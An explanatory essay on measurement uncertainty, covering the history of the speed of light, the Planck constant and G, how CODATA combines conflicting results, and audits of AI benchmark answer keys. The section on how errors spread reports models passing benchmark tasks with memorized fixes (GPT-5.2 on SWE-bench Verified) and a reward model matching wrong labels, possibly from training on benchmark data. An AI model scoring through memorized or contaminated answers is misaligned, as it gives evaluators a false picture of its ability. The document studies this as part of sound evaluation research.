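The same history shows how much a survey depends on the values it uses as the truth. If somebody had calculated a surprise index in 1942 using Birge's new recommendation as the standard, Michelson's value from the 1920s, 299,796 km/s, would have counted as a surprise. It differed from Birge's figure by 20 km/s and had a standard uncertainty of about 6 km/s. Measured against the present value, it was one of the best results of its time. Henrion and Fischhoff judged older values against later, far more precise ones, but the later values could also have shared an error.

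An index of 10–40% averages over many experiments of different quality, so it also does not give the chance that a particular value is wrong today. The value of *h* recommended in 2014, for example, differed from the number fixed in 2019 by only 1.4 times its stated uncertainty, despite the constant's history of jumps.

### Results that cluster around an expected value

Birge returned to the speed of light in 1957. Eight earlier results, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their probable errors implied, but all had been too low. He thought it unlikely that separate systematic errors would all have the same direction and about the same size. He suggested that a new apparatus at first gives results far from the accepted value, so the investigator looks for faults and corrects them until the result comes close, then stops looking.

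Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 but the accepted value is 95. A new apparatus has one fault that adds 6 and another that subtracts 11, so it reads 95 and nobody looks for a fault. If the second fault subtracts 5 instead, the apparatus reads 101. The experimenter looks for a fault, removes the one that adds 6, gets 95 and publishes. The correction was legitimate, but it moved the result from 1 above the true value to 5 below it.

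Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* collects cases of this kind. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured *g*, a number that relates the magnetism of electrons to their rotation. They expected 1 and obtained 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Ernest Nichols and Gordon Hull measured the pressure of light and found that it matched James Clerk Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later physicists found several mistakes in their arithmetic, and correcting them increased the difference to 10%.

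Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, made before 1973, of a parameter that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements since then have differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has explained why the earlier measurements clustered together.

Jeng also discusses the one quantity for which Henrion and Fischhoff did not find error bars that were too small. It was the ratio between the ohm as the unit system defined it and the ohm as the US National Bureau of Standards maintained it. The ratio would be exactly 1 if the bureau had calibrated everything correctly. Given their stated uncertainties, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing so closely with 1. Jeng concludes that the experimenters had steered towards the answer they expected. They may instead have overstated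 their uncertainties, which would produce the same pattern.

Physicists can prevent this kind of steering by hiding the answer from themselves. Jeng describes how William Fairbank's group measured electric charges on small metal spheres and found values close to −1/3, 0 and +1/3 of the electron's charge, as expected if free quarks exist. The group then added an unknown offset to the data, repeated the analysis, and removed the offset only when the calculations were finished. The charges came out at 0.189 and 0.253, which matched no major theory. Isaac describes a more elaborate version at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, for a measurement of the muon's magnetism published in 2021. An outsider altered the rate of the clock that timed the data, and six groups analysed the data with further offsets of their own.

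Blinding of this kind removes the temptation to stop at the expected answer. It would not have prevented Millikan's error, which came from a wrong value for the viscosity of air, because a blinded analyst can still use a wrong input.

### How measurements of the same quantity disagree

Measurements can also be compared with one another, without treating any of them as the truth. In an early complaint based on such comparisons, the statistician W. J. Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that two laboratories' values for a constant almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had estimated.

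Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, put numbers on such differences, using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. They came from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons in which several laboratories had measured the same sample or standard. Each quantity had at least five measurements. Bailey paired the measurements of each quantity in every possible way and calculated

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²),

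which is the difference between two results divided by its own standard uncertainty. If scientists stated their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, *z* would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and would almost never exceed 5. The table gives the observed shares, with a separate set of 320 measurements of seven physical constants.

| Measurements | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 | *z* above 10 |
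|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0 |

The constants did no better than ordinary quantities, despite their importance. This is partly because of the gravitational constant G, whose measurements are notorious for disagreeing. When Bailey left G out, very large disagreements became less common.

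The differences fit Student-t distributions, which resemble a bell curve in the middle but have much heavier tails, so large differences are much more common. Far from the centre, the chance of a difference larger than *z* falls roughly as 1/*z*^ν, where the number ν sets how quickly the tails shrink. For the nuclear data ν is about 2, so doubling *z* should divide the chance by about four. In the table, it falls from 3.3% for differences above 5 to 0.9% for differences above 10.

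Physicists therefore could not have solved the problem by increasing every uncertainty by the same factor. If all the nuclear physicists had doubled theirs, every *z* would have halved, but 0.9% of pairs would still have had a *z* above 5, over ten thousand times the rate for a bell curve. Doubling would also have made most results needlessly vague. Bailey found that physicists' stated uncertainties were typically about right or slightly too large in the middle of the distribution. Relatively few measurements, with errors their makers had not suspected, produced the extreme disagreements.

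Some of these errors have known causes. At NIST, a ring that held radioactive samples slowly slipped over 35 years, which distorted several measured half-lives. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant moved by 6.5 standard uncertainties between 2006 and 2010 because of a mistake in a long theoretical calculation. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31.

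Bailey attributes the large errors to the limits of researchers' checks. Researchers find most large faults by changing the conditions of a measurement, but they can make only a few truly independent checks, so they miss an occasional large fault. This explanation fits the data, though Bailey had to assume how common faults of each size are before anyone looks for them. Old and careless work is not the main cause, since the comparisons between laboratories have the heaviest tails and 93% of those data were less than 16 years old. Selective publication is not enough to explain the errors either, because if errors followed a bell curve, journals would have to reject millions of results for each false one that differed by five standard deviations.

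When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as masses and lengths, their results had much lighter tails. Even so, about one result in a thousand would differ by more than five standard uncertainties. The laboratories regularly compare their standards and share methods, which makes agreement easier but does not protect them against a fault in a method they all use. Results from the same laboratories' chemical analyses, such as measurements of mercury in salmon, had heavy tails.

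Physicists' results also agree better when they are published around the same time, which suggests shared expectations or methods. Bailey therefore treats the observed tails as a lower bound on how often large errors occur.

### The dispute between Bender and Taylor

By 1970 physicists had argued for decades about discarding conflicting data. Jesse DuMond, who produced several sets of recommended values after Birge, explained that a consistent set had to satisfy all the accepted theoretical relationships while staying as close as possible to a carefully selected list of measurements. This selection made the remaining measurements agree better, which reduced the final uncertainties. Grégis describes a 1970 conference where a panel discussed whether to abolish these adjustments of the constants.

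The astrophysicist Peter Bender wanted to keep the adjustments but change how evaluators handled conflicting results. When two results disagree, the first may be wrong, the second may be wrong, or both may have uncertainties that are too small. Bender proposed that evaluators give each possibility a probability and combine the outcomes, instead of discarding one result and stating an uncertainty as though that choice were certainly right.

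The speed of light can serve as a test. Suppose that an evaluator in 1949 had to reconcile Birge's 299,776 ± 4 with Bergstrand's 299,796 ± 2, and thought each equally likely to be right. Leaving out the third possibility for simplicity, the combined estimate is halfway between them, at 299,786. Each candidate lies 10 km/s from that point, so the standard uncertainty is

√(½ × 4² + ½ × 2² + 10²) ≈ 10.5 km/s.

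The present value differs from the combined estimate by 6.5 km/s, well within that estimate's uncertainty. An evaluator who had chosen Birge's value would have been wrong by four times its stated uncertainty.

Barry Taylor, who had led an adjustment published in 1969, thought that such compromises threw information away. He called widening the uncertainties "an admission of defeat" because it treated all the data as bad. He argued that most users did not need the last few digits, and that those who did would read the original papers. He cared less about the recommended values than about the work of producing them, which made physicists examine experiments critically and test theories against one another. He also thought a narrow uncertainty encouraged other physicists to try to prove the value wrong. But Taylor and two colleagues had themselves warned in 1969 that discarding inconsistent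 data made the results look more reliable than they were.

Later events supported Taylor on the choice between old and new speeds of light. In 1950 the evaluators Joyce Bearden and H. M. Watts recommended a value between the two groups of measurements, and raised the uncertainty of Bergstrand's newest result from 0.25 to 2 km/s to allow for unknown errors. Bergstrand's result was within 0.25 km/s of the present value. DuMond and Richard Cohen correctly discarded the older group in 1953.

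Narrow uncertainties can also help reveal a hidden error. After one of NIST's measurements of the Planck constant conflicted with other results, an entirely new research team checked every component of the experiment. According to Bailey, the team never found the cause, but the group's newer measurements were not anomalous. If all the laboratories had doubled their stated uncertainties to be safe, the conflict would have looked half as serious, and NIST would have had much less reason to investigate.

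The radar engineers are a harder case for Taylor. They needed an accurate speed of light but took the official value instead of going back to the original papers. The narrow uncertainty did not help Aslakson find the error either. He turned to the speed of light only as a last resort, and would probably have suspected it much earlier if the stated uncertainty had been 15 or 20 km/s. A narrow error bar may also strengthen the habit Birge described by giving experimenters a precise target at which to stop.

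Bender's proposal has a different weakness because it works only when results visibly conflict. In 1929 the six values of *h* agreed, and by 1942 several methods agreed on the speed of light. An evaluator who widened uncertainties only to cover discarded results would have had little reason to do so in either case, yet these were the recommendations that proved badly wrong.

Grégis writes that CODATA's general policy remains close to Taylor's. CODATA sometimes compromises, as in 2017, when it enlarged the uncertainties of conflicting measurements of *h*. Grégis suggests reading a stated uncertainty as what an experimenter should believe if no unknown error remains. Read that way, it is suitable for comparing experiments but doesn't guarantee that the value is safe to use. This matters to people who test drinking water for poison or check the strength of an aircraft wing, because they can't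 wait for later physicists to find an error.

One number cannot easily serve both a physicist testing a theory and an engineer setting a safety margin. Isaac supports the current international guidance that laboratories should list each source of uncertainty separately and not add arbitrary allowances for unknown errors. If evaluators also list the results they discarded, the physicist can use the narrow figure and the engineer can add a margin that suits the danger.

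## Audits of AI answer keys: how many answers are wrong and how errors are copied

Surveys of old constants rely on later, better measurements. Few people return to an answer key after its release, so auditors have to work out better answers themselves. Checking thousands of items this way is expensive, and many auditors first use a model to pick out the suspicious ones.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten popular test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used a method called confident learning to flag items where a trained model's prediction conflicted with the label, and people then checked the flagged items. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Removing or correcting those labels did not change the ranking of the models they compared. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report in *Automated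 Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) that a later team re-annotated MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and found errors in 6.49% of the items.

### Counts of faulty items in 2026

Audits published in 2026 give much higher figures. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark with the faulty question about four stars. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models then attempted each question eight times. In-house experts made the final decisions, accepting 668 items unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain.

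These numbers do not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong, because the reviewers accepted an item only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Among the items they did not accept at first, about half of the answers were still valid. In mathematics they judged 37% invalid, and in physics they could not reach a verdict on about two-thirds.

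Some of the corrections are themselves debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips carry out the two roles' calculations slightly differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value, but an engineer who measured the rate might well get the original answer.

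OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source program, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. Three engineers had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. For the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

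About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. The true share may be higher, because the engineers did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, where overly lenient tests would be more likely to turn up.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

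By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, so a pass on SWE-Bench Pro can be as misleading as a failure.

Wang and colleagues carried out the broadest audit. They had an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Major issues include not only wrong answers but also instructions that omit necessary information and software environments that lack a tool the task requires.

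The researchers reviewed 56 of the major findings by hand and confirmed 73% of them fully and another 18% in part. A version of the auditor found only 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. The auditor's findings also depend on the evidence it is given. On several benchmarks, the researchers ran it a second time with records of models' attempts. On average, the first run, which used the task alone, had reported a major issue in only 53% of the tasks where the second run found one. The 25.7% is therefore the share of tasks that one AI auditor flagged, and the share with real faults could be well above or below it.

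### Why items that models fail contain more errors

A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Auditors who start with the items that models fail will therefore find more errors than they would in a random sample. Benchmark builders often make a test harder by keeping only the items that current models fail, which also favors items with wrong keys. Humanity's Last Exam was built this way.

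Guo (2026) measured the effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Two teams had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could apply any selection rule to them and count the wrong labels among the images that remained. The table uses the more recent relabelling.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
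| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The relation behind the table is

share wrong among kept images = share wrong overall × (share of wrongly labelled images kept ÷ share of all images kept).

The figures in the last row imply that the rule kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but only 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones, so wrongly labelled images were about twelve times as likely to be kept. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified were the kind benchmark builders hope to find this way, correctly labelled and showing a single object.

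The effect can be large even when the original labels are very good. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only 0.8% of the test labels disagree with the majority of human votes. But one strict selection rule kept 13 of its images, and 7 of those were mislabeled.

ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of images that a model repeatedly failed, has the same problem. Guo found that 32% of the images the benchmark took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. The ImageNet-Hard paper had estimated 14.7% for the whole benchmark after its own inspection. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model failed, but about 10% of the images checked had wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. That estimate rests on one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 images. After the model had failed the images, people picked out the clear ones, which may have removed many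 of the errors.

These results show that it would be misleading to apply OpenAI's 59.4% to all of SWE-bench Verified, and even more so to other benchmarks. No audit so far gives an error rate for AI answer keys in general. Even for a single set of images, the rate depends on who does the checking. The share of wrong labels in ImageNet is 15.7% according to the older of its two relabellings and 11.1% according to the newer, and the two disagree about whether the label is right for 14% of the images.

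### Detecting errors from patterns of disagreement

Auditors can sometimes prove that an answer key contains errors without knowing the right answers. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to cases. One of them, PolicyGuardBench, asks whether a record of actions violates a policy. In its strictest test set, they found 60 groups of items with identical text but conflicting labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with the key on at least 61 of 11,545 items.

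Most wrong answers do not contradict another entry in the same key, so auditors need another way to find them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examines whether stronger models agree with the official answer more or less often than weaker ones. It uses answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain factual multiple-choice questions. In the other four, the task is to pick the best of several responses to a request. Developers use these four to test AI judges and reward models, which score answers during training.

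Land and Bikel first removed items that could not distinguish between models, mostly because every ordinary model had given the same answer. That left 19,164. They estimated each model's ability, θ, from items on which better models generally did better. They then fitted a curve to each item:

P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × *S*(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here *P* is the probability that a model's answer matches the key. *S* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 for very weak models to 1 for very strong ones, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets the curve's steepness. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, often by guessing, and an arbitrarily strong one matches it with probability *d*, the curve's upper limit. For a hard question with a correct key, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often and *d* is low.

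To test an item, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and compared how well each curve fit the models' answers. Suppose a question has two options, so *c* is 0.5, and *S* is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a weak, an average and a strong model. If *d* is 1, their chances of matching the key are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. If *d* is 0, they are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. Now suppose only the weak model matches the key. The first curve gives this outcome a probability of 0.55 × 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.007, and the second gives it 0.45 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.32. The second curve fits the answers far better, so the item is suspicious.

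The comparison flagged 874 items, which Land and Bikel ranked by how strongly the answers favoured the second curve. Excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste, the key was wrong for 98% of the top 100 and 95% of the top 200. Of all the flagged items, 81% were either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there were over 18,000 unflagged items, so the method missed about 550 doubtful items and caught about 710, a miss rate of roughly two in five.

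The precision figures depend on a model's judgment. There were about 20,000 items, too many for people to review, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which keys were wrong after reading strong models' arguments on both sides. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the group left the ranking almost unchanged, but errors that strong models share could still affect both the method and GPT-5.4's check of it. When people reviewed the top items, they agreed with many of GPT-5.4's verdicts but found that it sometimes judged a key correct when the choice was a matter of taste.

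Guo's results are a reason to be cautious about such checks. Guo had two recent models check the labels on a random sample of ImageNet images and flagged a label only when both models judged it wrong. This caught 47% of the wrong labels, but 32% of the flagged labels were correct. On ImageNet-A, the models found only one of the roughly 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. Models may judge text better than pictures, but Guo's figures, unlike Land and Bikel's, come from comparison with human labels.

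The method can also flag a correct key. On a question with a tempting wrong option, weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose that option. Land and Bikel think this happened with six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. They had assumed that its keys were right because experts wrote and checked them, so they counted these six as false alarms without determining the correct answers. They therefore recommend using the flags to choose items for review, not to change labels automatically.

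The method cannot detect a wrong key if strong models agree with it. It also needs many models. When Land and Bikel cut the group to 15, precision among the top 100 fell from 98% to 85%, and cutting it to 7 lowered precision to 71%.

### When a single model contradicts an expert

A single very capable model can expose errors in an answer key. GPT-6 Astra's answers helped physicists find mistakes in their own solutions. After those corrections, Chandra and colleagues credited the model with solving 49 of the 50 problems, and no model solved the remaining one.

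When a model disagrees with an answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the model is strong. Suppose that 4% of the key is wrong, that the model's errors are independent of the key's, and that the two never give the same wrong answer. The key is then wrong in only about 8% of disagreements if the model errs on half the questions, but in about 68% if the model errs on 2%. This helps explain why the small and mid-sized models used by Feng and colleagues exposed so few errors in a key that its makers had already audited.

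Independence is a strong assumption. Some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so the same mistake could be in both the model's answer and the key. Chandra and colleagues describe closely examining only the answers they had marked wrong, which would not reveal such a mistake. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two questions that did not fully specify a convention, and the team accepted the models' different choices.

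### How errors spread

Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and found three main sources of error. The most common was a mechanical rule for deciding which answer is best. RM-Bench, for instance, pairs good answers with copies into which a model inserted factual errors, and includes a brief and a detailed version of each. In the hardest pairs, the official best answer is the brief good one, and the alternative is the detailed flawed one. A reader may reasonably prefer the detailed answer if the flaw is small. The method flagged 32% of the hardest pairs about general chat. RM-Bench supplied 596 of the 874 flagged items, while the factual multiple-choice tests supplied only 32.

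Another source was questions without a single best answer, such as those with duplicate options. Land and Bikel point out that such questions may be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but are poorly suited to a test that treats each label as the truth.

The remaining source of errors was copying. Human labelling is expensive, so builders often make new benchmarks from old ones and treat the old answers as correct. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks contained errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single error sometimes appeared in many variants of the same question. JudgeBench, which tests AI judges, takes the answers to its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and the method flagged 14 of the 97 answers it could test.

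Copying makes agreement between benchmarks less informative. If an AI judge does well on both MMLU-Pro and JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the second result partly depends on the same reference answers as the first. Birge's six values of the Planck constant had the same weakness, since they relied on the same wrong value for the electron's charge.

Errors can also spread within a benchmark. OpenExempt tests how well models apply bankruptcy rules about which property a debtor can keep. Its answer key for one stage gives the maximum protected value of each asset, and later questions supply these figures as already solved steps. Xiao and Cai found that the final answers sometimes exceeded the supposed maximum. In one case, the key capped the protected value of a car at $4,450, but the final answer protected all $8,200. Such conflicts affected 33 of 100 records. Rerunning the benchmark's own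 program did not help because it reproduced the same figures.

Xiao and Cai tested whether the supplied figures affected models' answers. They rewrote 69 of the cases with explicit assumptions about ownership and eligibility, so that each had a definite answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly with the original figures, 68 with corrected figures and all 69 with no figures, when it had to work out every step itself. Corrected figures helped GPT6 Luna less, raising its score from 66 to 68, and did not help Gemma 4 31B, which went from 65 to 64. Both of these models also answered all 69 correctly with no figures. Each model answered each version only once, so differences of one or two answers mean little.

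A model may also learn the errors in a key. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel's method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Most of these items offer two answers, so a model that guessed would agree about half the time. The other reward models agreed less often than that because they tended to choose the better answer, which the key marked as wrong.

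Skywork's developers may have trained the model on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or tuned it to do well on them. They have not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not tell which. The model could also have learned the same bad rule that produced the labels. Whatever the cause, agreeing with the wrong labels raised its benchmark scores.

OpenAI found more direct evidence of memorized answers on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the software release that had introduced the parameter. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of the tasks, all three reproduced some of the original fixes. Flawed tests can therefore favour models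 trained on the answers over models that solve the task as written.

### Effects on scores and rankings

A faulty answer key may lower every model's score without changing the models' ranking. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the original and revised versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Every model scored 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points higher on the revised version, and the ranking stayed the same except that two models no longer tied for fourth place. The ranking did change on the items whose question or answer had been revised, where GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

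Xiao and Cai corrected two benchmarks without changing the models' answers. The first, RuleArena Tax, uses a tax form with a line where the filer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that produced the answer key did not apply this rule. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when the filer owed $703. The correction changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. It reduced Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 correct answers to 4, but the order of the three models stayed the same.

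The second was a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. The answers in the key were right, but the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. When the correct amount was zero, it also rejected every whole-number answer, including zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, the three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 correct answers to between 87 and 91, and GPT6 Luna fell from first place to last. Only a few answers separated the models before and after the fixes, so neither set of scores establishes which is best at tax law.

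Wang and colleagues removed the tasks in which their auditor had found issues and recalculated published results. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. The rise is hard to interpret because removing tasks that models fail will raise the average even if the tasks are merely difficult, and for this analysis the auditor had seen records of the models' attempts. The researchers tested whether the models' failures had caused the auditor's additional findings and concluded that they had not.

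Audits that re-examine only rejected answers can only raise scores, because they never catch wrong answers that were marked correct. When Guo accepted corrected labels as well as the original ones on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo used only the images with corrected labels and accepted only those labels, accuracy rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. The best model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had matched wrong labels, and these losses cancelled nearly all of the gain.

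## Repeated measurement of the gravitational constant

Auditors usually examine each answer in a key once or twice. Physicists have been measuring the gravitational constant, G, since Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment, and the current recommended value combines sixteen results published between 1982 and 2019. These results disagree by much more than their stated uncertainties allow. In April 2026, NIST published the first repeat of a precise measurement of G with the original apparatus, and the new result disagreed with the old one.

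### Why G is hard to measure

Isaac Newton's law gives the attraction between two masses as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

so an experimenter has to measure the force, both masses and the distance between them. The force is tiny. Two one-kilogram masses with their centres 10 centimetres apart attract each other with about 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ newtons, the weight of 0.7 micrograms. Electrical forces are far stronger, and small stray charges can spoil a measurement. In a hydrogen atom, as Lu (2020) points out in *New determination of the gravitational constant G*, the electrical attraction exceeds the gravitational one by 39 orders of magnitude.

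Cavendish hung a beam with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire and placed heavier balls nearby. The attraction between the small and heavy balls turned the beam until the twisted wire pushed back equally hard. Twelve of the sixteen modern results come from versions of this device, the torsion balance. Larger masses would increase the force, but the experimenter must also know exactly where the material in each mass lies. Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* (2026) reports that an error of one micrometre in a distance in the NIST experiment could change the measured value of G by more than 12 parts in a million.

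Nothing can shield a torsion balance from the gravity of its surroundings. In *Atmospheric Newtonian noise in torsion-balance measurements of the gravitational constant G*, Mohanta and Shikano (2026) calculated the effect of changes in air density. They found it too small to explain the present disagreement between measurements of G, though it may matter to future experiments that aim for a precision of one part in a million.

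Physicists could check the Planck constant by two very different routes because equations connect it to electrical standards and to the masses of atoms. No such equation connects G to the other constants, so physicists can't use them to check it, and CODATA calculates it separately, as the 2022 edition of *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* explains.

Astronomy doesn't provide an accurate enough check either, so physicists can test a laboratory measurement of G only against other laboratory measurements. A satellite's motion reveals only the product of G and the Earth's mass. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (Jentschura, 2026) reports that this product is known to about 5 parts in 10¹⁰, but physicists need G to work out the Earth's mass. The paper also describes the first measurements of G in space, aboard the LISA Pathfinder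 spacecraft, which had uncertainties of about 6%. Observations of the early universe constrain G to about 2%.

### The recommended value since 1986

CODATA has issued eight regular recommendations since 1986. The table gives the values in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with standard uncertainties in parentheses.

| Adjustment | Recommended G | Relative uncertainty, parts per million | Change in uncertainty |
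|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6.67259(85) | 128 | |
| 1998 | 6.673(10) | 1,500 | **grew about twelvefold** |
| 2002 | 6.6742(10) | 150 | fell |
| 2006 | 6.67428(67) | 100 | fell |
| 2010 | 6.67384(80) | 120 | **grew by 20%** |
| 2014 | 6.67408(31) | 47 | fell |
| 2018 | 6.67430(15) | 22 | fell |
| 2022 | 6.67430(15) | 22 | none |

CODATA increased the uncertainty of its recommended value for the gravitational constant in 1998 because PTB, the German institute, had obtained a value about 0.6% above the 1986 recommendation and nobody could explain the difference. Moore (2001) reported that a team from the BIPM and Birmingham University believed it had found the reason, and CODATA's next recommendation was ten times more precise.

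The official value of the gravitational constant became less certain in 2010, as it should when new evidence conflicts. Two new experiments had small stated uncertainties but disagreed with each other and with earlier work, according to the 2010 edition of *CODATA Recommended Values*.

The 1986 value differs from the present one by twice its stated uncertainty. Every value since 1998 lies within one stated uncertainty of the present value, a much better record than Henrion and Fischhoff found for older constants. Agreement with the present value is an easier test than agreement with the true value, because successive recommendations reuse many of the same measurements and could share an error. Still, CODATA had deliberately widened the uncertainties, and so far they have been wide enough to cover later changes in the recommended value.

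### How CODATA combined sixteen conflicting results

For G, a least-squares adjustment reduces to a weighted mean. Each result *G*ᵢ with standard uncertainty *u*ᵢ gets a weight *w*ᵢ = 1/*u*ᵢ², and the mean is

*G* = Σ*w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.

If the results are independent, the uncertainty of the mean is 1/√(Σ*w*ᵢ). CODATA also allows for weak correlations between a few of the results, which hardly affect the answer.

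The normalized residual of a result is its difference from the mean divided by its own stated uncertainty. For the BIPM's 2014 result it is

(6.67554 − 6.67430) / 0.00016 = 7.75.

The table lists the ten results that contribute more than 1% each. The weights are approximate because they ignore the correlations.

| Laboratory and year | G, 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² | Normalized residual | Share of weight |
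|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, 2000 | 6.674255(92) | −0.5 | 17% |
| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67559(27) | 4.8 | 2% |
| Measurement Standards Laboratory, New Zealand, 2003 | 6.67387(27) | −1.6 | 2% |
| University of Zurich, 2006 | 6.67425(12) | −0.4 | 10% |
| Huazhong University, China, 2009 | 6.67349(18) | −4.5 | 4% |
| BIPM, 2014 | 6.67554(16) | 7.75 | 6% |
| University of California, Irvine, 2014 | 6.67435(13) | 0.4 | 8% |
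| Huazhong University, 2018, first method | 6.674184(78) | −1.5 | 23% |
| Huazhong University, 2018, second method | 6.674484(77) | 2.4 | 24% |
| JILA, Colorado, 2018 | 6.67260(25) | −6.80 | 2% |

Two results from one Chinese university carry nearly half the weight, and they differ by 2.7 times the uncertainty of their difference. Nine of the sixteen results have residuals above 2 or below −2. If the uncertainties were stated correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, there would probably be one or none.

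CODATA allows no normalized residual above 2, so its task group multiplied all sixteen uncertainties by an expansion factor. The largest residual, 7.75 for the BIPM's 2014 result, required a factor of at least 7.75/2, or 3.875. The group used 3.9, which reduced that residual to 1.99 and the residual of JILA's result to −1.74.

Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor reduces every weight by the same proportion, so the mean stays the same and only its uncertainty changes. Without the factor of 3.9, that uncertainty would have been about 0.000038 instead of the published 0.00015.

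The Birge ratio, named after Raymond Birge, measures how well a set of results agrees as a whole. To calculate it for independent results, one squares the normalized residuals, adds them up to get χ², divides by the number of results minus one, and takes the square root:

*R* = √(χ²/(*N* − 1)).

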